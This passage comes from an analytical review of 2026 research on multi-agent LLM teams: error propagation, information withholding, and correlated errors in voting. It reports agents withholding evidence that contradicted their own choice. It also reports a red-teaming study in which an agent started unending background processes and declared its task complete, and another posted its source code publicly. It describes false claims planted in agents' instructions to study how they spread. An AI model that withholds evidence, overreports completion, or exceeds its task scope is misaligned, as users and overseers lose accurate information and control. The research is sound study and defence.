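Consilience, which Babu and colleagues published in August 2026, uses a controller to manage the conversation. After each message, every agent reports how likely it considers each option. From these reports and the transcript, the software calculates how uncertain the group is, how far its members disagree, whether the last message repeated old information or added new evidence, how long the discussion is, and whether the group has become confident too early. It combines these into one score, where lower is better.

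The controller then picks one of four interventions. In the simplest version, it follows fixed rules. If the group is confident but its recent evidence is weak, the controller has an agent challenge the leading option. If the agents disagree, it asks for clarification, and if they repeat themselves, it asks for new evidence. Otherwise, it invites a contribution from an agent that has said little. It assigns challenges and clarifications to the agent whose view differs most from the group's, and requests evidence from the agent that has spoken least, because that agent is the most likely to have information it hasn't shared.

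Before carrying out an intervention, Consilience tries out all the possible ones from the same point in the discussion. The regret of a choice is how much lower the discussion score is after it than after the best alternative. Conformal prediction uses earlier recorded discussions to set a limit on regret. With 99 earlier discussions and a permitted error rate of 10%, for example, the limit is the 90th smallest regret. If a new discussion resembles the earlier ones, the controller's choice stays within the limit at least 90% of the time in any given round. If the choice exceeds the limit, the system substitutes the best alternative. The guarantee applies only to the discussion score one step ahead, not to whether the team's answer is right.

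Across 12 models on HiddenBench, the rule-based controller averaged 83%, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 100%. The best controller equalled or beat the full-information condition for 11 of the 12.

The improvement is striking, but it's unclear how much of it came from the controller. Consilience's prompts label some facts "visible only to you" and include an instruction to share evidence that bears on the decision, while HiddenBench's prompts have neither. All four interventions also prompt the speaker for evidence in some form, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points on average. The conformal step made almost no difference to accuracy, since the rule-based controller averaged about 82% on the same 12 models without it. A fairer test would have let agents take turns with the same labels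 on their facts and the same request for evidence.

Beating the full-information condition also does not mean that a team is better than one well-informed agent. The full-information agents answered without any discussion, whereas Consilience uses a lot of computation. With four agents and four possible interventions, each new message takes four trial messages and 16 reports of belief, or 20 model calls, not counting the calls that assess the messages. A single agent with all the facts might also have done better with that much computation.

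*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that the details of the set-up matter. Its teams discussed HiddenBench tasks for five rounds and decided by majority vote. Teams using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 64.2% before any special training. The same model scored 14.9% in Babu and colleagues' experiments, where the agents took turns. One can therefore learn little about a model from its HiddenBench score without also knowing how its agents talked and voted.

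### Training agents to share

Chen and colleagues wanted to change the model itself. They trained it on an artificial task in which agents see different parts of a table of ratings and must find the option with the highest total. Because the whole table is known to the experimenters, they can calculate what each message is worth. They define the team's surprisal as

Φ = −Σ log₂ P(correct option | what agent *i* knows),

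summed over the agents. A message earns a reward for the amount by which it lowers Φ. If a rating raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, each of them gains one bit and the message is worth two. If both already knew the rating, it is worth nothing. Questions earn a reward in the same way, based on what a truthful answer would be worth.

This training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on HiddenBench from 64.2% to 75.0%, although the training didn't include HiddenBench. The share of private facts that the agents disclosed rose from 68.5% to 74.3%. Disclosure can't fully explain accuracy, because the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 64.6% before training while disclosing only 24.5% of its private facts. Perhaps some tasks don't need every fact, or the measure misses facts that agents paraphrase.

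Chen and colleagues also labelled conversations from three benchmarks with the MAST failure modes. Withholding information appeared in 18.5% of conversations before training and 18.7% after it. In the original MAST traces, it accounted for 0.8% of labels. The contrast suggests that withholding is much more common when agents have something to withhold, although a share of conversations can't be compared directly with a share of labels.

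*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) trained groups over several generations on tasks modelled on HiddenBench. It compared each group with as many independent agents as could run on the group's computing budget. Each of these agents had one member's share of the facts, and the baseline counted as a success if any of them was right. Untrained groups scored 15 points below this baseline. The first trained generation beat it by 6 points and the fifth by 23. An agent working alone stayed below 18% throughout, so the groups were combining facts. The answers counted as correct were those the untrained model gave when it had all the facts, so the test measured how well groups pooled information, not whether their conclusions were true.

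### Newer models hold back selectively

The models in the original HiddenBench study date from 2025 or earlier. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran nine models in August and September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They told the agents that each held private information, and in every round an agent could post one of its private facts on a shared board. Under these conditions, discussion produced large gains on HiddenBench.

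They also built a harder task, in which five agents choose between two job candidates. All five see three findings favouring the weaker candidate and one favouring the stronger. A typical agent also has three private findings, two for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so it sees a total of four for the weaker and three for the stronger, and prefers the weaker. If this is true of all five agents, their pooled findings favour the stronger candidate 11 to 8. No single finding rules out a candidate the way a flooded bridge rules out a route, so each agent has less reason to share its private findings.

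On this task, Mansuri and colleagues split a team's accuracy into two parts: how often the agents disclose enough evidence to settle the question, and how often they answer correctly once they have. The older GPT-4o-mini was better at disclosing evidence but worse at using it than the newer models, which reason at length before answering. The newer models tended to disclose findings that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right answer. Switching off their reasoning increased the gain from discussion.

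Besides facts, agents can withhold disagreement. Mansuri and colleagues model this with three rates. An agent that privately disagrees with the majority goes along with it in public with probability *c*, and in that case also adopts the majority's answer privately with probability *a*. When agents do voice disagreement, γ is the net rate at which this moves others towards the right answer. If nearly the whole team is wrong, the few agents who are right multiply in each round by

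1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ.

This is above 1, so that the right answer spreads, only if *c* is below γ/(γ + *a*). With *a* = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the limit is about 0.55, and a team whose agents hide their disagreement more often than that stays wrong. The reasoning models hid their disagreement less often than the others, but they adopted the majority's answer privately so readily that their limit was lower still, and they remained above it under every instruction tested. (The "private" answer here is the model's reply to a separate query that promises not to show it to anyone, which may not reflect any settled view.)

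As the model predicts, teams further above their limit gained less from discussion, both on HiddenBench and on the hiring task. But teams with a wrong majority recovered more often than the model predicts. They recovered when private facts reached the common board, and the model's equations have no term for new facts.

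## Does one agent's mistake grow as it passes through the team?

In many teams, each agent builds on the previous agent's output. Suppose, for illustration, that a task takes ten steps, each step comes out right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Adding a checker after every step helps, but how much depends on which errors it catches. A checker that repairs 80% of errors cuts the error rate per step from 5% to 1%, and the team then succeeds 90% of the time. A checker that shares the worker's blind spot might repair only 30%, which leaves an error rate of 3.5% per step and a success rate of 70%. Adding a second checker would raise the success rate to 78% if it caught 30% of the errors the first one missed, but the rate would stay at 70% if both missed the same errors.

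This arithmetic assumes that checkers never spoil correct work. It also treats mistakes as separate events that add up but don't individually grow. In a real team, other agents read a mistake and may repeat it or build on it.

### How an error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a mistake spreads through a team much as epidemiologists model an infection. They represent the team as a network, with an arrow from one agent to another if the second reads the first's output, and follow one false claim through it. They count an agent as having adopted the claim once its output asserts the claim or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

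The model has two main parameters. β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after reading one other agent that holds it. δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim by the next round, for example because it corrects itself. If sᵢ is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim now, the probability in the next round is

(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ)],

where the product runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The first term covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it. The second covers an agent that doesn't hold it yet and picks it up from at least one of the others.

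Because of the product, an agent is more likely to adopt a claim when it reads more agents that hold it. If β is 0.37, an agent that reads one such agent adopts the claim 37% of the time. With two, this rises to 60%, and with four, to 84%. The formula treats each exposure as an independent chance of adoption, even if all four agents are repeating the same original mistake.

While few agents hold the claim, their expected number changes each round by a factor of roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A). Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the network's table of connections, which measures how strongly the network feeds a claim back into itself. The model's threshold is βρ(A) = δ. Above it, agents pick up the claim faster than they drop it, so their expected number grows.

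To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in teams of five agents and counted how many agents had repeated it after each of five rounds. The table shows their estimates and the spectral radius of each network.

| Network | ρ(A) | β | δ | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Hub and four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

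In the fully connected team, the number of agents holding the claim at first multiplies by about 2.5 per round. To stop this growth, δ, the probability that an agent drops the claim, would have to exceed 1.48, which is impossible. Getting below the threshold therefore requires making agents less ready to adopt claims or cutting some of the links between them.

The chain never crosses the threshold, because each agent passes the codeword to only one other and nothing comes back. The codeword still reached 92% of the agents. The threshold indicates whether an error multiplies, and an error that doesn't multiply can still reach the end of the chain. In the refund team, the planner's incomplete specification had to be passed on only once, to the coder, to cause harm.

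These estimates come from agents repeating a meaningless codeword, which is different from believing a false claim. The model's close fit is also unsurprising, since Xie and colleagues adjusted two parameters to match four points on each curve. When they fitted the model to logs of teams that had received false claims, its typical error rose from 3 or 4 percentage points to about 17. They describe the threshold as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

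### Planted errors in six frameworks

In a more realistic test, Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice in the first agent's instructions, saying that a data source had moved. They tested teams of three or four agents built with six popular frameworks. In five of the frameworks, every agent relied on the notice in every run, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89% of agents did. Some teams included a reviewer, but the reviewer did not reliably stop the spread.

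The way the agents were connected determined how the error spread. In a chain, it moved one agent at a time. In a team with an orchestrator, it spread to all the workers at once after the orchestrator adopted it. When all the agents shared one conversation, it reached everyone within three steps.

How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In both LangGraph and CrewAI, an error planted in the orchestrator reached the whole team. An error planted in a worker had an average infection rate of only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. An orchestrator can therefore keep a worker's mistake from spreading.

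This experiment probably exaggerates how easily ordinary mistakes spread, because the notice was in the instructions, which developers train models to follow. A reviewer that couldn't find out the notice was outdated had no reason to object. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a bluntly stated false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely affected the team's final output. The main exception was MetaGPT, where the claim affected the output in 46.7% of runs on one set of tasks.

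False claims that looked more credible got into the final output in most runs on five of the six frameworks. A model's own mistakes may resemble these more than the blunt ones, because if one copy of a model produces a claim, another copy is likely to accept it as plausible.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time, because later work builds on them. That seems likely, but their measurement doesn't test it. They corrected teams at step 2, 4 or 6 and found 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work. A later correction leaves more time for contaminated work to accumulate, so these numbers would rise even if late corrections worked just as well as early ones.

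### Blocking false claims between agents

The remedy in *From Spark to Fire* is a filter that intercepts every message between agents. It breaks each message into factual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the filter sends the message back to its author with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. It can pass on uncertain claims with a warning label or have a language model check them against a knowledge base.

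The table compares three settings of the filter with a simpler approach, in which each agent reviews its own output before sending it. A run counts as clean if the planted claim doesn't affect the final output. The token counts cover only runs whose output was clean and usable.

| Protection | Clean runs | Tokens per clean, usable result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 12,749 |
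| Filter, uncertain claims labelled only | 89% | 21,227 |
| Filter, uncertain claims from key agents checked | 93% | 30,844 |
| Filter, all uncertain claims checked | 94% | 57,610 |

These figures are averages over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the false claim. In the worst case for the least resource-intensive filter setting, only 58.3% of runs were clean. With self-review, 73% to 100% of runs were clean when the claim was blunt, but at most 19% were clean when it was credible. An agent that accepted a claim when it wrote its message usually accepted it again when it reviewed the message.

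Detecting false claims without blocking them did little to help. When Xie and colleagues left detection on but turned blocking off, only 3.1% of runs were clean, compared with 2.2% without any protection. The filter also depends on a knowledge base that they built themselves, so it would presumably work less well on subjects where nobody has written down the right answer in advance.

In the model, the filter mainly lowers β. In a team where every agent reads every other agent, the least resource-intensive setting cut β from 0.26 to 0.05, and the share of agents holding the claim at the end fell from 76% to 17%. This team was still above the model's threshold, so the claim was probably still spreading, but too slowly to reach most of the team before the task ended.

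### Two agents in an endless conversation

Two agents that read each other's output form the smallest network in which a claim can return to the agent that made it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how such agents behave when they run continuously in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six agents email accounts, access to chat servers and control of their own virtual machines, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them.

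Two of the agents, Ash and Flux, ran on the model Kimi K2.5. Their owner panicked and shut Flux down when the two seemed stuck in an endless exchange, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. Shapira and colleagues then tried four ways to produce a real loop.

A researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, declared the files stable and stopped. The researcher then asked it to monitor a file that each check would alter. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete.

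In the third attempt, Ash and Flux were supposed to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare with the copy's. Ash worked out what was happening but didn't step in. Flux resolved the confusion on its own after about six minutes.

Finally, the researcher told each agent to answer every message from the other with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Without being asked, the agents also designed a protocol for coordinating agents.

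The exchange was short enough that all nine days of it would fit easily into the 200,000-token context of Anthropic's research agent. The agents were following their instructions, which included no stopping point. The loop is a real example of what Cemri and colleagues call not knowing when to stop. It isn't evidence that two agents make each other's errors worse, because the test measured how long the exchange lasted and how many tokens it used, not whether it became less accurate. Shapira and colleagues do report unsafe practices spreading from agent to agent, but their study was designed to find out what can go wrong, so it can't show how often this happens.

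### Do teams do worse than single agents?

Planting an error shows how it spreads, but not whether teams make more mistakes than single agents in ordinary work. Kim and colleagues tested this in the 2026 revision of their paper by comparing a single agent with the four team arrangements described earlier, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The teams generally had three working agents, all on the same model, and every arrangement had the same tools and task prompts.

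The table gives a single agent's average success rate on each benchmark, and how far above or below that rate the best and worst team arrangements scored.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8%, orchestrator | +57%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2%, peers | −35%, independent |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6%, peers | −11%, independent |
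| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, orchestrator |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

These are relative changes; the best result in financial analysis was a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change over all benchmarks and team arrangements was −0.3%, but the changes varied widely, and without financial analysis the average would be about −15%. The figures for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench are less certain because each combination attempted only 20 tasks.

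Two examples from the logs help explain the contrast between finance and Minecraft. In the financial task, a single agent searched for merger news, opened company filings and then followed one lead after another without searching broadly enough. In the team, one agent looked at regulation and news, another read the filings and a third assessed the effect on the business. None had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combined their findings at the end.

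The Minecraft task was to craft a wall out of a stone called diorite. A single agent needed three turns to look up the recipe, move six blocks onto the crafting grid and craft the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, although looking it up takes no time, and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see it. Only the third agent's work was necessary. The job was too small to divide, and the team spent much of its budget on messages about it.

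Kim and colleagues say that they gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, but other figures in the paper cast doubt on this. According to the appendix, a single agent could take at most 10 steps, a team of peers 27, and the workers under an orchestrator 45. The paper also reports that single agents had about three times as many successes per token as orchestrated teams, although the two succeeded almost equally often (46.6% and 46.3% of the time). If both figures are right, the orchestrated teams must have used about three times as many tokens. If the budgets were unequal, they probably favoured the teams, so the comparison makes teams look better than they are.

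Team size also mattered, but the evidence on it is mixed. Kim and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns. They conclude that on a fixed budget, each agent has too little room to reason once a team grows beyond three or four. In their test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, performance peaked at seven agents.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The idea is that coordination always adds overhead, and a capable single agent leaves less room for improvement to offset it.

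The 45% threshold comes from a regression, a statistical model that predicts success from several factors at once. In this model, adding agents helps less the better a single agent already does. This effect has a coefficient of −0.236 and a p-value of 0.004 (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect). It cancels the general benefit of more agents, which has a coefficient of 0.040, when the single-agent score is 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations above average, or about 45%.

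Both coefficients are uncertain. The estimate of 0.040 could easily be zero or negative (p = 0.487), which would move the threshold. The other coefficient is statistically significant (p = 0.004) in a test that treats the 260 results as independent, but they come from only six benchmarks. A stricter test that accounts for this gives p = 0.105, which is not significant.

Kim and colleagues still call this saturation effect their most robust finding. But the coefficient they cite as passing the stricter test is a different one, for the single agent's score itself. Its positive value shows only that success rates in general are higher on tasks where single agents do well.

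The benchmarks don't divide neatly at 45% either. Teams of peers did slightly better than single agents on WorkBench, where single agents score well above the threshold, but teams gained almost nothing on Terminal-Bench, where single agents score well below it.

Results from three newer models give some support to the general idea, but not to the exact number. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone, and its best team improved on that score by 7%. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 36% and 34% alone, and their best teams improved on those scores by about 40%. The regression wrongly predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three models, although it had correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations that the researchers held back from the original data.

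A builder can reasonably expect a team to help less when a single agent already does well. Whether the parts of the task can be done separately seems at least as important, since finance and Minecraft had the largest effects in opposite directions.

### Do independent teams make 17 times as many errors?

The paper's best-known finding is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. This does not mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes.

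The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues call it trace-level amplification. They also define a task-level measure, which divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's, and they put this at only about 1.1 to 1.3. From the average success rates in the paper, one can work it out for each arrangement:

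| Arrangement | Tasks failed | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Orchestrator with workers | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Peers | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

So independent teams failed about 18% more often than single agents, and the other teams failed about as often as single agents did.

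The 17.2 figure cannot measure an error cascade either, because the agents in an independent team never read each other's work. The team also had no way to catch mistakes, since the aggregator only joined the agents' outputs. If two agents were right and one was wrong, all three answers went into the result. An independent team with a simple majority vote might have done considerably better.

Trace-level amplification doesn't predict success well either. In the regression, neither amplification alone (p = 0.658) nor its combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332) had a significant effect. Its combination with the single agent's score did have an effect, which passed the stricter test (p = 0.030). Arrangements with high amplification did worse as the single agent got better. But the researchers used the same amplification value for an arrangement across every model and benchmark. With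 only five values, the regression can hardly separate amplification from other differences between arrangements.

Communication reduced factual errors in the agents' work. Teams whose agents or orchestrator checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Orchestrators were particularly good at keeping agents from losing track of something established earlier, which happened at a rate of 8.3% in their teams, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. But communication also introduced new errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. The rate of these errors was 1.8% under an orchestrator and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which have the most complicated rules for who talks to whom. Despite making fewer factual errors, the communicating teams completed about as many tasks as single agents.

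### Thirteen teams with two models

Nearly all of these teams ran on a single model. Kim and colleagues also tried 13 mixed-model teams on BrowseComp-Plus and compared each with a team that ran entirely on the stronger of the mixed team's models.

The seven teams with an orchestrator all did worse, by an average of 12.6 percentage points. The six teams of peers did better by an average of 2 points, too small a difference to mean much on a benchmark of 100 questions. Orchestrated teams did better when the stronger model was used for the workers rather than the orchestrator. A Claude team, for example, scored 42% with the stronger model as the workers and 37% with it as the orchestrator.

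The comparison with single-model teams is less clear for Claude than for the other models, because the paper gives different baselines. The team that scored 42% is 1 point below a team running entirely on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one part of the paper and 10 points above such a team in another.

These runs are weak evidence on whether different models make different mistakes. Twelve of the 13 teams paired a stronger and a weaker model from the same company, so any benefit from variety can't be separated from the harm of using a weaker model. Only one team combined models from different companies, with Gemini 2.5 Pro directing GPT-5 workers. It scored 17%, which was the lowest score of any team and 20 points below its single-model baseline.

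## Do the mistakes of agents built on one model cancel out?

The independent teams in Kim and colleagues' experiments just joined their agents' outputs, but a team can vote instead. Many developers already do this with a single model by running it several times on the same question and taking the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency. Voting works well if the agents make different mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake they all make.

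### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument for voting dates from 1785, when the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) states the theorem for language models with two conditions. Each voter must be right more than half the time, and the voters must err independently, so that learning that one voter is wrong doesn't change the odds that another is. If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

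Take five independent agents that are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

Eleven such agents would reach about 99%. But if each agent were right less than half the time, the theorem implies that a larger team would be more likely to choose the wrong answer.

### The same vote with one model

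Copies of one model don't meet the independence condition, because the same questions tend to be hard for all of them. On a test of 100 two-choice questions, for example, a model might be right 95% of the time on 80 questions, with only occasional random errors. On the other 20, it has a misconception and is right only 20% of the time. One agent still averages 80%, as in Condorcet's case, but the result of the vote is very different.

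| Questions | One agent | Majority of five | Majority of a very large team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 easy ones | 95% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 20 hard ones | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| All 100 | 80% | 81% | 80% |

One agent misses 20 questions on average, 4 through slips and 16 through the misconception. A vote of five removes nearly all the slips but misses about 19 of the hard questions. In the refund program, a typing error is a slip that four other coders would probably outvote. But if the model tends to overlook the clock changes, most of the five coders will overlook them, and the faulty version will win the vote.

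Adding more agents doesn't help here. Three agents score 81.5%, slightly more than five do, and the score falls back towards 80% as more are added. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports that researchers have also seen vote accuracy rise and then fall with real models.

The example also shows why agreement among the agents is weak evidence that an answer is right. A unanimous answer from this team is wrong almost one time in ten, compared with about one time in a thousand if the five agents erred independently.

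### Error correlation and the effective number of agents

Copies of a model err independently on any one question, because the software draws each answer at random. This is why Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, write that independent sampling has zero correlation "by construction". But the person using the team doesn't know which questions are hard. Over the whole test, one agent's mistake is a sign that the question is probably hard, so the other agents are probably wrong too. In the example, an agent is wrong 20% of the time overall, but 65% of the time when another agent is wrong.

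Error correlation puts a number on this, and one can calculate it from how much the model's accuracy varies between questions. Call the accuracy on a given question *a* and its average over the test *ā*. The error correlation is

ρ = Var(*a*) / [*ā*(1 − *ā*)].

In the example, the accuracy is 0.15 above the average on 80% of the questions and 0.60 below it on the other 20%. The variance is therefore 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.09. Dividing by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 gives a correlation of 0.56. If every question were equally hard, the variance and the correlation would both be zero.

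The correlation leads to the effective number of agents. Suppose someone averages the results of *N* agents, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of that average as

[*ā*(1 − *ā*)/*N*] × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

The term in the second pair of brackets is the penalty for correlation. A smaller team of independent agents would have the same variance if its size were

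*N*ₑ = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

The formula comes from survey sampling, where statisticians use it for samples whose members resemble each other. The five agents in the example count as 1.5 independent agents. Adding more agents can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 1.8 here.

The effective number of agents describes the variance of an average, and it doesn't determine how accurate a vote will be. For example, suppose two models both average 80% accuracy with an error correlation of 0.25, so five copies of either count as 2.5 independent agents. The first model is always right on half the questions and right 60% of the time on the other half. The second is right 90% of the time on 80 questions out of 100 and 40% of the time on the remaining 20. With enough copies, the vote's accuracy approaches 100% for the first model, which is right more than half the time on every question,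 but only 80% for the second, which is usually wrong on 20 of them.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a team grows, the error rate of its majority approaches the share of cases in which each agent is right less than half the time. Correlation slows the approach to this limit, but the majority of a large enough team gets the wrong answer only on questions that the model usually gets wrong. To predict whether voting will help, a builder therefore needs to know how many such questions there are, which the effective number alone doesn't show.

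### Programs that fail together

Software engineers ran into the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter selects the majority output. Engineers proposed the method in 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but used it mostly in safety-critical systems because each extra version cost about as much as the first. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with the method again.

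The method relies on separately written programs failing independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why they may not. In their model, each input has some chance of making a version written to the specification fail, which they call the intensity of coincident errors. If some inputs are trickier than others, two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never meet. The same reasoning applies to the 100 questions. Two independent agents that are each wrong 20% of the time would both be wrong on 4% of questions, but the agents in the example are both wrong on 13%.

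*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Participants at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and each version ran on a million test cases. The versions were individually very reliable. But *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that several failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level for the particular problem they had set, according to their conclusion as quoted on Ganssle's blog for embedded-software engineers.

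Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed what the two had done and written. A more constructive response was *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which shows that in a generalised version of Eckhardt and Lee's model, joint failures become less likely if the teams use different development methods.

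Voting can still help, and Eckhardt and Lee also worked out a condition under which several versions are better than one. But the experiment undermines the practice of multiplying failure rates as if the versions were independent. Different people wrote the 27 programs, whereas copies of a model share all their training, so agents built on one model probably have even more errors in common.

### Ten traders on one model

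In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of agents built on the same model. The agents chose between one correct and one incorrect answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. When they answered separately, their error correlation averaged 0.679 across four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, ranging from 0.588 for Llama 3.1 to 0.833 for Mistral. At the average correlation, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more agents would never raise that above about 1.5.

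Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B then bet on the answers in a simulated prediction market. An answer's price rises as agents buy shares in it, so the price serves as the group's estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. On each question, the agents took turns over three rounds. On its turn, an agent saw the current prices, stated its answer and its confidence, and bought shares if its confidence was higher than the price. Each agent began with $100 and kept its winnings for later questions, so agents that had been right before had more influence.

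Begin and colleagues report that the ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, and conclude that shared errors wiped out the benefit of having a crowd. The difference is too small to establish that the market did worse, because each run had only 50 questions and the margin of error on the 67.6% over five runs was 5.2 points either way. One of the paper's tables also gives 67.6% for a market in which one of the ten agents was told to bet against the truth. The appendix reports 68.0% for ten honest agents in one experiment and 70.4% in another.

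Adding agents made no clear difference to the market's accuracy. It was right 67.6% of the time with five agents, 68.0% with ten, 66.0% with 20 and 69.6% with 40. This is what one would expect if the agents mostly got the same questions wrong.

The way the market works may be part of the reason. The agents reported 90% to 100% confidence almost regardless of their accuracy, so the size of their bets carried little information. The choice of questions matters too. TruthfulQA consists of questions that mislead people, and models learn from text written by people. Even agents built on different models had an error correlation of 0.396 on these questions.

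### Does preference training cause the correlation?

Begin and colleagues argue that the main cause is preference training, in which a developer trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. They took three models that had already learned to follow instructions from examples, and compared them before and after a form of preference training called direct preference optimization.

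| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | One agent's accuracy before | One agent's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The comparison is good because the Princeton models start from identical weights and differ only in the preference step. That step evidently raised the correlation, and results from the two Tulu models suggest the same effect.

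The size of the Princeton increase is misleading, though. Before preference training, that model was right 54.3% of the time on questions with two options, which is close to guessing. Random guesses don't correlate, so some of the increase may mean only that the model had stopped guessing. Begin and colleagues say that the low starting accuracy doesn't affect the increase because the weights are identical. Identical weights rule out other causes, but a model that is close to guessing is still not a fair baseline.

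In the Tulu models, well over half of the final correlation was present before preference training. A Llama model that had only been through pre-training (initial training on large amounts of text) had a correlation of 0.36. So preference training adds to a correlation that comes from earlier training and the questions themselves.

It is also unclear how much harm the added correlation does. Suppose further training made the model in the 100-question example consistent, so that it was always right on the 80 easy questions and always wrong on the 20 hard ones. The error correlation would rise from 0.56 to 1, but the accuracy of a five-agent vote would fall only from 81% to 80%. The model would still be weak on the same questions, but it would make fewer random errors on the others.

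Begin and colleagues tested the effect of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.3 raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.85, while accuracy hardly changed (69.3% and 71.2%). To find out whether preference training creates new shared mistakes, one would have to count the questions that most agents get wrong before and after it. For the large Tulu model, whose accuracy rose by ten points, that number may well have fallen.

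Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44, but the market's accuracy rose only from 70.4% to 73.2%, well within the margin of error. This partly answers Anwar and colleagues' question about "personalities". *Model Capability Dominates* reports a similar result from a 2026 mathematics competition, where telling each run to use a different strategy, such as working backwards, didn't help.

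### When wrong answers differ

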